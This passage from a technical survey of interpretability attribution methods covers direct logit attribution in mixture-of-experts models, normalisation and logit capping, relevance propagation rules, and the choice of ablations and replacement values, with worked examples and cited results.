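where $g$ is the weight of the expert that drops out. The jump is at most an eighth of the difference between the two experts' outputs, since the lowest of eight weights that sum to one cannot exceed an eighth. But a token in Qwen3-30B-A3B passes through 48 routers, and a swap at one changes the input to all the later ones.

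A write can affect the router without directly affecting the logits because the two read different directions. The router reads $h$ only through the 128 rows of $W_g$. Ye and colleagues used this to split $h$ into a part the router can read and a perpendicular part it cannot. The direction that matters for a logit difference may lie mostly in the unread part. Even a write entirely in the unread part can change the scale of the norm before the router. This multiplies all 128 scores by the same positive number, so the same eight experts run, but their weights become more even or less even.

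In six MoE models, Ye and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the highest-scoring expert. Classifiers given the readable part predicted the current layer's expert about 99 percent of the time, but the next layer's only about 35 percent. A component that influences routing in one layer may therefore have little direct influence on routing in the next. Classifiers given the unread part predicted the next layer's expert 65 to 75 percent of the time, and Ye and colleagues infer that experts turn this part into the next routing signal. The classifiers alone are weak evidence for this, because the unread part also predicted the current layer's expert about 67 percent of the time, although it cannot influence that choice.

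### Interventions on routers

Athmaram and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-A3B Python code that ended in a colon, as in "total:", after which the model would normally write a type such as "int". In each of 32 layers, they added 8 to the router score of one expert, chosen because the model often uses it for the colon in clock times. Digits rose from 8.7 to 79.2 percent of the output. When they raised the scores of random experts instead, the share was 1.8 percent.

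At the first altered layer, the experts receive the same input they would have received without the alteration, so the choice of experts alone started the change. Direct logit attribution (DLA) would attribute the digits to whichever experts and heads produced them.

The intervention was stronger than anything in normal use, giving the promoted expert a weight of about 0.96, compared with about 0.42 for a typical top expert. In a related test with experts that the model uses for religious words, Athmaram and colleagues set the weight to 0.42. This still made religious words 3.45 times as probable as in the unaltered model (95 percent interval 1.44 to 9.82). The effect disappeared at a weight of 0.125, an equal share among eight experts.

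They also removed single experts that the model had selected without intervention. On 64 prompts about religion, this did not reliably damage predictions of religious words more than removing a comparable expert did. Routers can therefore control the output, but it is less clear how much any one expert they normally select matters. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports a much larger effect, though it was among the largest the paper found. Removing one expert after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" reduced the probability of "brain" from 15.6 to 3.9 percent.

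Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured what happens in later layers when one expert replaces another. They replaced experts in two or three layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B, at the last position of multiple-choice questions. They predicted each change in the logit difference from first and second derivatives at five points between the old and new expert outputs. They then repeated the replacements with the later layers' choice of experts fixed, though the weights given to those experts could still change.

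| Model | Prediction error, later choices free | Prediction error, later choices fixed | Average effect size retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 0.0553 logits | 0.0002 logits | 91.2% |
| Gemma 4 | 0.1215 logits | 0.0014 logits | 92.8% |

Switches in later layers therefore caused nearly all the prediction error, even though the average effect was almost as large without them. Using 20 points instead of five hardly helped, because derivatives on either side of a switch do not measure the jump at the switch itself. The averages may still hide individual cases in which a switch greatly changed the effect.

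The effects of separate replacements were also not additive. Xu and colleagues summed the measured effects of single replacements to predict which five of 32 combinations would have the largest effects. This identified only 69 percent of the top five in Qwen3.6 and 77 percent in Gemma 4. A method that also estimated later switches identified 79 and 83 percent, but it currently takes more computation than running the altered model.

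Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, found a similar problem when attributing a logit to the input tokens. For a smooth function, integrated gradients should add up to the change in output between a blank input and the real one, given enough steps. In the MoE model OLMoE-1B-7B, the median mismatch over 60 questions was 121 percent of that change with 50 steps and 47 percent with 200. When Nguyen kept the experts chosen for the real input throughout, the mismatch fell to 37 and 17 percent, so expert switches explain most of it but not all. The token rankings were still useful, since deleting tokens in order of attribution had a stronger effect than deleting them in random order for 91 percent of the outputs tested.

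### Interference through the norm before attention

Routers exist only in MoE models, but almost every current transformer has a norm before attention. It can let information that a head doesn't read change where the head attends. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, consider a vector $x=p+c$, where $p$ encodes a token's position and $c$ encodes everything else. Suppose a head's key projection reads only $p$, so that $W_Kc=0$. The key is still

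$$k=W_K\frac{p+c}{\rho(p+c)}=\frac{W_Kp}{\rho(p+c)},$$

so its length depends on $c$. Menary and colleagues prove that full independence requires each kind of information to have a fixed length and to be perpendicular to all the others.

If $c$ is longer at one position than at another, a head that should attend to the first may switch to the second. Rescaling the query alone cannot cause this, because it multiplies every score by the same number. To measure sensitivity to such interference, Menary and colleagues added random noise to the lengths of queries, keys and values in a small model trained on addition. Among heads that attended almost entirely to one token, 1 percent switched to another token when the noise reached 11 percent. Noise of 1 percent in every layer reduced accuracy by at least 10 percent, mainly through heads whose attention was more spread out. They did not observe real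 interference, and they expect a trained model to manage it on familiar inputs.

Qwen3 also normalises queries and keys, which removes this form of the problem. Normalising $k$ cancels $\rho(p+c)$, so content that the key projection ignores cannot affect the score. Qwen3 does not normalise values in this way, so the earlier scale still affects what the head copies.

Everything the key projection reads still shares one scale. Suppose a key is $(3,0)$ and the query is $(1,0)$. After both are rescaled to length 1, the score is 1. If another component adds $(0,4)$ to the key before rescaling, the rescaled key is $(0.6,0.8)$ and the score falls to 0.6. Splitting the score with frozen scales assigns that component zero, because it wrote nothing along the query. No published study seems to have measured how often this matters in Qwen3.

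### Norms after a block and capped logits

So far the stream has been a plain sum of the components' outputs. *Gemma 2* (2024), the report on an older family of Google models, describes two designs that change the sum. One adds a second norm after each attention or MLP block $f$:

$$x_{\ell+1}=x_\ell+\text{RMSNorm}_{\text{post}}\bigl(f(\text{RMSNorm}_{\text{pre}}(x_\ell))\bigr).$$

If the heads in a layer produce $a_1,a_2,\dots$ with sum $o$, the stream receives $\gamma_{\text{post}}\odot o/\rho(o)$. A correct DLA must apply the same gain and scale to every head:

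$$\text{DLA}(a_h)=\frac{w\cdot(\gamma_{\text{post}}\odot a_h)}{\rho_0\,\rho(o)} .$$

The terms add up to the correct total only when they include the extra norm and $\rho(o)$ is frozen. If two heads produce $(3,0)$ and $(0,4)$ and the gain is 1, the first head adds $(0.85,0)$ to the stream, but it would add $(1.41,0)$ without the second. Heads in the same layer can therefore change each other's contributions even though none takes another's output as input. Nobody appears to have measured the size of this effect in Gemma 2.

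The other design caps the logits. If $o_y$ is the raw logit for token $y$, Gemma 2 outputs

$$\psi(o_y)=30\tanh(o_y/30),$$

which always lies between −30 and 30. (It applies a similar cap of 50 to attention scores, so splitting a score into pairs explains the value before the cap.) The residual terms add up to $o_y$, not to the capped logit, and adding the same number to every raw logit no longer leaves the prediction unchanged.

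| Raw logits | Raw difference | Capped logits | Capped difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 8 | 2 | 9.65 and 7.82 | 1.83 |
| 30 and 28 | 2 | 22.85 and 21.96 | 0.88 |

A component that raised both raw logits by 20 would have no DLA for their difference, yet it would halve the model's actual preference. It would thus lower confidence without involving the final normalisation. One can report DLA for the raw logits and label it as such. To explain the capped logits, one must multiply each token's terms by that token's observed ratio $\psi(o_y)/o_y$ before subtracting. The total is then exact, but the ratios are additional frozen quantities.

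*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compared Gemma 2 with and without the final cap. A first-order approximation described Gemma 2's output differently from that of other models, and the cap accounted for most, but not all, of this difference. The comparison used patches of whole internal states, so it does not measure the error in the DLA of single components.

### Several residual streams

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, proposed a larger change, in which a model keeps several residual streams and mixes them between blocks. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a recent language model with four. If the rows of $X_\ell$ are the $n$ streams before block $\ell$, the update is

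$$X_{\ell+1}=H_\ell X_\ell+b_\ell\,F_\ell(a_\ell X_\ell).$$

The row $a_\ell$ combines the streams into one input for the block $F_\ell$, the column $b_\ell$ sets how much of the block's output each stream receives, and the $n\times n$ matrix $H_\ell$ mixes the streams.

Suppose the model finally combines the streams with weights $r$, so that the vector before the output matrix's norm is $x=rX_L$. A component $c$ written by block $\ell$ arrives there as $\alpha_\ell c$, where

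$$\alpha_\ell=r\,H_{L-1}\cdots H_{\ell+1}\,b_\ell,\qquad \text{DLA}(c)=\alpha_\ell\,\frac{w\cdot c}{\rho_0}.$$

Mixing moves content between streams without rotating it, so one number per block, $\alpha_\ell$, is enough to correct the DLA. If the mixing matrices $H_\ell$ are unrestricted, their product can greatly amplify or shrink early outputs. *mHC* (2025) prevents this by making the entries of each $H_\ell$ nonnegative and each row and column sum to one. If such a model simply adds its streams at the end, mixing does not change the total, and $\alpha_\ell$ is the sum of the entries of $b_\ell$, the block's write weights. Suppose a block writes with weights 1 and 0.5 to two streams, which then exchange a tenth of their content. The weights become 0.95 and 0.55, which still sum to 1.5. *GHC* (2026) notes that several recent models use a simpler variant without mixing, where $\alpha_\ell=r\,b_\ell$.

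These formulas hold $a$, $b$ and $H$ fixed. In the common dynamic version, the model computes them from the streams at each token, so a component can change how strongly the model writes later outputs or carries earlier ones forward. DLA does not attribute either effect to that component.

In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) intervened on a 781-million-parameter model with four *mHC*-type streams. They set two streams to zero, then restored one and measured how much of the damage to the model's predictions this repaired. With streams 0 and 1 removed, restoring stream 0 repaired 84 percent of the damage on average, and restoring stream 1 repaired 59 percent. These sum to 143 percent, so the streams' separate contributions overlap and don't add up to their joint effect. Peng and colleagues froze the mixing matrices during these tests, so the results exclude any effect the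 missing streams would have had on the mixing. No published work seems to compare DLA with total effects in a model of this kind.

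## Attribution rules that make the totals exact

Norms, gates and attention weights multiply or divide what components write, and DLA holds them fixed so that its credits add up to the output. Other methods keep the total exact by splitting the credit for each product between its factors. Several rules do this, and they often give very different credits for the same total.

### Splitting a probability across layers

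DLA's terms add up to a logit but, because of the softmax, not to a probability. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) splits the probability exactly across layers to find where in the model a prediction arises.

Let $h_L$ be the residual vector after layer $L$ at the predicting position. Let $f(h)$ be the probability that token $y$ would get if the model applied its final normalisation and output matrix to $h$ straight away:

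$$f(h)=\text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(h)\bigr)_y .$$

Reading intermediate layers in this way is an older technique called the logit lens. Nguyen picks layers $L_1<\dots<L_k$, where $L_k$ is the model's final layer, and a baseline vector $h_{L_0}$, which is an average over the sequence.

The method then applies integrated gradients, adding up the gradient times each small step along a path from one point to another. Between two chosen layers, write $\Delta_j=h_{L_j}-h_{L_{j-1}}$ and follow the straight line $h(r)=h_{L_{j-1}}+r\Delta_j$. The credit for layer $L_j$ is

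$$\text{IG}_j=\int_0^1\nabla f(h(r))\cdot\Delta_j\,dr .$$

By the chain rule, the integrand is the derivative of $f(h(r))$ with respect to $r$, so the integral equals $f(h_{L_j})-f(h_{L_{j-1}})$. Summing over the layers gives

$$\sum_{j=1}^k\text{IG}_j=f(h_{L_k})-f(h_{L_0}),$$

because every reading in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

### What the integral adds

The integral adds nothing to the layer totals. Each total is the difference between two logit-lens readings, so subtraction gives it directly, and any other path between the same two vectors would give the same number. The paper's default version cuts each stretch into steps and sums the observed changes in $f$, without computing gradients. This gives the same difference whatever the number of steps. Nguyen says this version filters out steps where the gradient is large but the output doesn't move,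 but that can't affect a total that depends only on its endpoints.

Nguyen concedes that the telescoping is elementary and says the paper's contribution is an additive split of a probability. But Nguyen also criticises the logit lens for giving biased readings at intermediate layers, and the differences between those readings are therefore biased too.

The integral would matter if one wanted to divide a layer's total further. A single layer adds an attention output $a$ and an MLP output $m$, so $\Delta=a+m$ and

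$$\text{IG}=\int_0^1\nabla f(h(r))\cdot a\,dr+\int_0^1\nabla f(h(r))\cdot m\,dr .$$

These two parts add up to the layer's total, but each depends on the path, so the endpoint readings alone don't determine either one. *IG-Lens* gives attributions only for whole layers.

Splitting up the probability also gives equal writes unequal credit. Suppose only two tokens are plausible and they start out equally likely, and two layers each add 2 to the logit difference between them. Ignoring normalisation, the probability of the favoured token rises from 0.50 to 0.88 and then to 0.98. The earlier layer gets credit of 0.38 and the later one 0.10, although DLA would give each a term of 2.

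### A question about Vietnam

The paper's numerical tests confirm the algebra. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the totals were the same with 4 steps as with 64. The paper works through one example, the question "What is the capital of Vietnam?" with the answer "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." The model has 16 layers, and its tokeniser splits "Hanoi" into two tokens. The table shows how much each stretch raised the probability of four answer tokens. Nguyen omits the layer 16 column, so its values here come from subtraction.

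| Token | Baseline to layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 0.959 | 0.033 | −0.081 | 0.080 | 0.009 | 1.000 |
| is | 0.029 | 0.753 | 0.188 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 1.000 |
| H | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.704 | 0.277 | 0.984 |
| anoi | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.190 | 0.590 | 1.000 |

The word "capital", which is already in the question, is readable by layer 12, while the city's name becomes readable only in the last two layers. The first column covers twelve layers, so it can't show at which of them "capital" became readable. The credits also depend on which layers one picks, as Nguyen acknowledges. If the list had started at layer 14, that layer would have received 0.911 for "capital" instead of −0.081.

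The layer 16 column does have a causal meaning. Removing the last layer's output from the final vector leaves $h_{15}$, so 0.590 is the direct effect of layer 16 on the probability of "anoi", which for the last layer is also the total effect. The other columns compare vectors that lack the later layers' outputs, and the model never makes a prediction from such a vector.

Nguyen sends readers who want a layer's total effect to DLA-style methods, which is a mistake, since DLA also leaves out what later layers do with an output. The paper further argues that one cannot have both total effects and an exact sum. That is too strong. One could remove the layers one after another, recompute the whole model each time and record each drop in probability. The drops would telescope in the same way, although each layer's share would depend on the order of removal. (Averaging over all orders gives Shapley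 values.)

It is still an open question whether the credits identify the layers that matter. Nguyen defines the onset layer as the layer by which some fixed fraction of the probability is readable, and proposes to test whether ablating it does more damage than ablating other layers. The paper has no results from this test.

### A constant normalisation scale

*IG-Lens* recomputes the final normalisation at every reading. An older approach keeps the sum by treating the scale as a constant, as DLA does, but at every norm in the model. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, studied BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in missing words and apply LayerNorm to the stream itself after each block. If $y=\sum_jy_j$ enters a LayerNorm with mean $\mu$, standard deviation $\sigma$, gain $\gamma$ and bias $\beta$,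 then

$$\text{LN}(y)=\sum_j\frac{y_j-\mu(y_j)}{\sigma(y)}\odot\gamma+\beta .$$

Kobayashi and colleagues call this a "distributive law". It is exact because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means and every term has the same divisor. As in DLA, no $y_j$ gets credit for its effect on $\sigma(y)$. The method also treats the attention weights as fixed.

They used the formula to measure how much of a token's new vector comes from other tokens. In BERT-base, the average was 97 percent when they counted only attention weights and 85 percent when they also counted the lengths of the copied vectors. Including the residual connection lowered it to 22 percent, and including LayerNorm lowered it to 19 percent. Earlier work had assumed that attention and the residual connection contributed equally. The vectors behind these percentages add up exactly, but their lengths don't, because two long vectors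 can cancel, so the 19 percent is a comparison of lengths and not a share of the output.

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) extended the rule to the second LayerNorm in each BERT layer, combined the scores across layers, and compared the result with gradient-based token scores on movie-review sentences. The rank correlation was 0.73 with neither norm included, −0.21 with only the first, and 0.77 with both. Adding an exact rule for the first norm alone therefore made the scores far worse, presumably because the two norms partly undo each other, though gradient-based scores are themselves an uncertain standard. The combined scores were also inexact because they left out the MLP's own output, which the method could not decompose linearly.

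### Passing relevance backward

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the logit and works back toward the input. It treats the logit as an amount of "relevance" and makes each layer hand on all it receives. In a linear layer with outputs $z_j=\sum_ix_iw_{ij}$, the input $x_i$ receives

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_iw_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j .$$

Each output's relevance is divided among the inputs in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays the same. If the layer has a bias, the bias also receives a share. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the input tokens' relevances sum to the logit only when all biases are zero.

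Norms and attention need rules of their own. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, showed what happens without them, when one simply multiplies each input by its gradient. Across a LayerNorm,

$$\sum_iR(x_i)=\left(1-\frac{\text{Var}(x)}{\varepsilon+\text{Var}(x)}\right)\sum_iR(y_i),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, only about one part in 100,000 of the relevance survives. As at the final normalisation, the gradient along the input itself is close to zero. In attention heads the sum fails too, by an amount that depends on how the attention scores vary together with the content.

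Ali and colleagues made the relevance scores sum correctly again by holding the attention weights and the normalisation scale constant during the backward pass. All the relevance at a head then goes to the content the head copied, and the query receives none. The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku were computed with the same two quantities held constant.

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that excluding the softmax and the norms avoids the problem of explaining them. At each product, AttnLRP gives half the relevance to each factor, as the halving rule in *RelP* does. Half of a head's relevance goes to the values and half to the attention weights. From the weights it passes through the softmax to the scores, and then half goes to the queries and half to the keys. If weight $A_j$ holds relevance $R(A_j)$, its score $s_j$ receives

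$$R(s_j)=s_j\Bigl(R(A_j)-A_j\sum_iR(A_i)\Bigr).$$

This step does not preserve the total. For example, if every score is zero, the softmax still produces equal weights, but the formula gives every score zero relevance. Arras and colleagues compare the missing part to the share a bias takes, so the sum is exact only if one counts that part separately. For normalisation, they describe holding the standard deviation constant as a usual simplification in such methods.

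### Two exact answers for 2 × 3

Suppose a neuron has a gate value of 2 and a content value of 3, so its activation is 6. The table compares the credits from the two LRP rules with those from two calculations that are not designed to make the credits add up to 6.

| Method | Gate | Content | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the gate constant | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Split equally | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Multiply each value by its gradient | 6 | 6 | 12 |
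| Set each value to zero in turn | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The rules in the top two rows both give an exact total but assign different credits. Each removal takes away the whole 6, so no exact rule could match both. The gradient calculation matches both here only because its credits don't sum to the output.

Integrated gradients can reproduce both exact answers. If both values start at zero, raising them together along a straight line gives each of them 3. Raising the gate to 2 first leaves the product at zero, because the content is still zero, so the gate gets 0 and the content then gets 6. For this product, choosing between the two LRP rules is therefore the same as choosing a path. The baseline also matters. A straight line from $(1,1)$ gives the gate 2 and the content 3, which add up to the product's change from 1 to 6.

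Arras and colleagues left integrated gradients out of their comparison partly because, without a known right answer, they had nothing to guide the choice of baseline. One can reply that every ablation also needs a replacement value, and that a baseline at least makes the comparison explicit. The objection applies less to *IG-Lens*, because its layer totals don't depend on the path and only the first depends on the baseline.

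### Carrying the target backward

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, pass back a vector instead of amounts of relevance. Their method, LTP, begins with the target token's row of the output matrix and works out, for each position and layer, the direction in which a write would raise that token's logit. A component's score is the dot product of its output with this "effective target". Going back through one layer, the target $t$ becomes

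$$t_{\text{mid}}=t+g_{\text{MLP}}(t),\qquad t_{\text{new}}=t_{\text{mid}}+g_{\text{attn}}(t_{\text{mid}}).$$

The unchanged $t$ carries a component's direct contribution, as in DLA. The $g$ terms add the component's influence through the MLP and the attention heads, with the normalisation scales frozen.

LTP divides the influence of each product among its factors in fixed shares. For a gated neuron, it sends half back through the content and half through the gate, where it replaces the SiLU function with multiplication by the observed $\sigma(z)$. For an attention head, it sends half through the values and a quarter each through the queries and keys, whereas UNPACK sends a third through each of the three. LTP uses the derivative of the softmax, so a component that raises all of a head's scores equally gets no credit for it.

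As in AttnLRP, the softmax step stops the scores from adding up to the target logit. On 200 factual prompts, Jantsch and colleagues report a normalised residual of 0.73 between the target logit and the sum of the scores at the input. If this is the gap as a share of the logit, the sum leaves out nearly three quarters of it. They describe the loss as a small proportion, about 2.3 percent in each layer, but over the 32 layers of a model such as Llama-3.1-8B that would come to 74 percent. Multiplying inputs by their gradients left a residual of 1.01, about what one would get if the scores summed to zero.

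According to the paper, LTP doesn't take an exact sum as an axiom, and its rankings are good without one. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LTP scores for all 1,024 heads on 200 name-completion prompts had a correlation of 0.80 with activation patching results, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39. The paper's explanation is that roughly 900 heads have almost no effect, so their order is mostly noise.

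They also varied how much influence goes through content (values and the content side of gated neurons) and how much through control (queries, keys and gates). Sending everything through content would make the sum exact in a model without biases, since nothing would then pass through the softmax. But LTP identified important heads and neurons best with about 20 percent on content, and did much worse at higher settings. For input tokens, 50 to 70 percent worked best. They chose a default of 50 percent for both as a compromise between the two tests, rather than deriving it from the model.

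### One function, two explanations

Because relevance rules work step by step, they can give different answers for networks that compute the same function. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, show this with the product 2 × 3 × 4. Splitting equally at each multiplication gives:

| Order of multiplication | Credit to 2 | Credit to 3 | Credit to 4 |
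|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Both rows sum to 24. Removing any one factor takes away the whole 24 in either case.

To see whether this happens in a trained network, they built two small image classifiers that used attention without a softmax. The classifiers had the same weights and computed the same function, but multiplied queries, keys and values in different orders. AttnLRP's pixel scores for the two had a correlation of only 0.79. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both because it depends only on the function. Its scores were still inaccurate, with a correlation of −0.37 with the effect of removing single pixels. The same correlation for AttnLRP was close to zero in both networks.

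Ordinary attention has a softmax between its products, which rules out regrouping them. This gives defenders of AttnLRP an answer, and You et al. acknowledge that it prevents a direct test in real transformers. But this defence doesn't apply to mixture-of-experts models, where a neuron multiplies a router weight, a gate and a content value with nothing in between to fix the order. Equal splitting gives the router weight half the credit if the code multiplies the gate and content value first, but gives the content value half if the code multiplies the router weight and gate first.

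### Which rule predicts removals?

You and colleagues also tested BERT on two sets of film reviews, SST (short) and IMDB (longer). They compared each method's token scores with the effect of masking one token at a time. They also removed tokens in order of importance, starting from either end of the ranking, and measured the gap between the two curves. A larger gap means the ranking better separates important tokens from unimportant ones.

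| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Gap, SST | Gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, constant attention weights | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

On SST, the rule that ignores attention weights agreed with the effects of removing single tokens much better than AttnLRP did, and the largest gains came from using it in the middle and later layers. You et al. blame AttnLRP's softmax rule, which relies on a derivative at the observed scores and can therefore poorly predict the effect of removing a token. On IMDB the two rules agreed with removals about equally well, and on the gap measure each rule did better on one of the two datasets.

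Achtibat and colleagues, by contrast, reported that AttnLRP was more faithful than earlier methods on models including Llama 2 and Mixtral 8x7B. The two studies used different models and mostly different measures. BERT is also small and old, and masking a token can put a model in an unusual state, so the BERT results don't settle the question for current models. LTP's best setting for components put most of the influence on control paths, which suggests the opposite of the SST result.

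### Uses of an exact total

An exact total helps find bugs in relevance propagation, as it does in DLA. Arras and colleagues suggest setting all biases to zero and checking that the relevances then sum to the logit. An exact total also lets us relate the size of each score to the model's output, as Achtibat and colleagues argue. Under the chosen rule, a credit of 0.5 is then 5 percent of a logit of 10. LTP's scores can't be read this way while their sum leaves out most of the logit.

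A researcher choosing which components to ablate needs speed and a good ranking more than an exact total. LTP took 129 seconds to score Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a reading-comprehension dataset, while activation patching took 5,371 seconds. The researcher could use LTP's scores to shortlist heads and patch only those, but in the name-completion test a shortlist of 20 would have missed six of the 20 heads that patching ranked highest.

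## Measuring what a total leaves out

LTP and similar methods can shortlist components, but their scores don't measure how much of a component's effect passes through attention patterns or normalisation scales. One can measure this by ablating the component with those quantities frozen, then letting the model recompute them one kind at a time.

### Freeze, then release

In an attention-only model, the procedure takes one ordinary run and four ablated ones:

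1. Run the model and record every attention pattern and normalisation scale.
2. Ablate the component with patterns and scales frozen at their recorded values.
3. Ablate it with the scales live, meaning that the model recomputes them, and the patterns frozen.
4. Ablate it with the patterns live and the scales frozen.
5. Ablate it with both live, which gives the total effect.

The table shows invented results for one component.

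| Patterns | Scales | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Frozen | 1.0 |
| Frozen | Live | 0.7 |
| Live | Frozen | 2.2 |
| Live | Live | 1.6 |

The drop of 1.0 with everything frozen can differ from the component's DLA because it also includes what later heads copy from the component. If the DLA were 0.4, copying would account for the other 0.6.

Releasing only the scales changes the drop by −0.3, and releasing only the patterns changes it by +1.2. If the two pathways acted independently, releasing both would change it by +0.9. The actual change is +0.6, so the interaction term is −0.3. One likely source of this interaction is the scale before each head, which also rescales the head's queries and keys, but this rescaling has no effect while the patterns are frozen.

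Shapley values divide the interaction by averaging over the order of release:

$$\text{scale}=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.7-1.0)+(1.6-2.2)\bigr]=-0.45,$$

$$\text{routing}=\tfrac12\bigl[(2.2-1.0)+(1.6-0.7)\bigr]=+1.05 .$$

The two values add up to exactly the joint change of 0.6, but dividing it between them this way is a convention, as is splitting a product equally. It is therefore worth reporting the four measured drops as well.

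A third pathway, such as the MLP gates, needs eight ablated runs, one for each combination of frozen and live. Adding a fourth, the choice of experts, makes sixteen. If a pathway stays live in every run, its effect is part of every measurement.

Published studies usually compare only two of these runs. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) disabled attention heads with later attention patterns either live or frozen, and reported similar results. *Whose Effect Is It?* made a larger comparison by copying the whole residual vector from one prompt into another in six small models, at 18,221 combinations of task, layer and part of the sentence. Freezing every later attention pattern left 90 percent of the summed effect on the logit difference. The study froze only the patterns, so the missing 10 percent corresponds to the step from 0.7 to 1.6 in the example, not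 the step from 1.0 to 2.2. Effects with opposite signs can also cancel in such a sum.

The share of the effect due to attention routing depends heavily on the intervention. When the same study copied only one direction of the vector, a direction trained to push the model toward the other answer, freezing the attention patterns removed 39 percent of the summed effect. A trained direction can increase attention to a position even where copying the whole vector leaves attention unchanged.

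### What to put in the component's place

Suppose again that a component writes $(0,6)$ into a stream that ends as $(1,7)$. Setting its output to zero raises the logit from 0.2 to 1 by changing the final scale. But if the component writes $(0,6)$ on every prompt, replacing its output with its average changes nothing. Replacement with the average measures only the effect of what varies between prompts, so it misses the effect of the constant part, which zeroing includes.

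Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that ablating a component deletes its information about the prompt but may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant output that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest to the original's. They compared this "optimal ablation" with other replacements on name completion in GPT-2 Small. The last column compares each method's ranking of components with the ranking obtained by substituting outputs from a matched prompt with different names.

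| Replacement | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's damage (median) | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Output on another prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Average output | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical head or MLP, zeroing the output did about nine times as much damage as replacing it with the best constant. Li and Janson attribute all the extra damage to spoofing, because neither zero nor the constant carries any information about the prompt.

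Replacing activations with zeros and replacing them with averages have more similar effects in several other models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) compared the drops in grammatical accuracy that the two replacements caused. The correlation was at least 0.988 in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the models with high correlations, the average activations were close to zero. This agrees with a small test in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), where removing five heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on maths problems by 40.6 with zeros and 36.3 with averages. An average near zero makes only these two replacements similar, so using an output from another prompt as the replacement could still pass misleading information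 to later layers.

The prompt that supplies the replacement also matters. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared swapping a key word for a similar one with adding random noise to its embedding. When they patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL to restore a fact, the peak effect was two to five times higher with noise. On name completion in GPT-2 Small, noise made head 0.10 appear to hurt the answer, although it normally helps by attending from the second "John" to the first. The corrupted prompt had itself disrupted the routing by largely removing that attention. They recommend swaps for this reason.

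A coding mistake can matter more than any of these choices. Zeroing part of an attention layer's final output doesn't remove one head, because the output matrix has already mixed all the heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared this with zeroing the head before the matrix. The effects from the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the top five heads didn't overlap.

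### Which output, and which average

The choice of output measure affects the interaction as well as the size of each effect. Suppose the model in the freeze-and-release example starts with a logit difference of 3 between two possible answers. The table gives the example's results as changes in the probability of the favoured answer.

| Quantity | Logit difference | Probability, in percentage points |
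|---|---|---|
| Drop with everything frozen | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Change from releasing scales | −0.3 | −2.8 |
| Change from releasing patterns | +1.2 | +19.1 |
| Change from releasing both | +0.6 | +7.9 |
| Interaction | −0.3 | −8.4 |

The interaction is half the size of the joint change when measured in logits, but larger than the joint change when measured in probability. The extra interaction comes from the softmax over the vocabulary, not from attention or normalisation. Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the answer. With swapped names, Zhang and Nanda detected only one of GPT-2 Small's two suppressing heads by measuring probability, but both by measuring the logit difference.

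Averaging over prompts also requires choosing between signed and absolute changes. If routing adds 1.2 on half the prompts and subtracts 1.2 on the other half, the signed average is zero and the average absolute change is 1.2. The signed averages for the pathways and their interaction add up to the average total, but the absolute averages don't, which is one reason the ratio $1-\text{DE}/\text{TE}$ is not a share.

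Such sign changes occur in practice. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) scored the connections between components on ten samples of prompts from the same task. Across samples, 9.1 percent of connections in GPT-2 and 6.5 percent in Qwen-2.5 had both positive and negative scores. Each score was already an average over many prompts, so the sign may vary more often between single prompts.

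### Why gradients miss routing

Gradient estimates avoid most of these runs, but they can fail badly when a head's softmax is saturated. Suppose a head chooses between two positions and the first has an attention score 10 higher than the second. Its weight is

$$A=\frac1{1+e^{-10}}=0.99995 .$$

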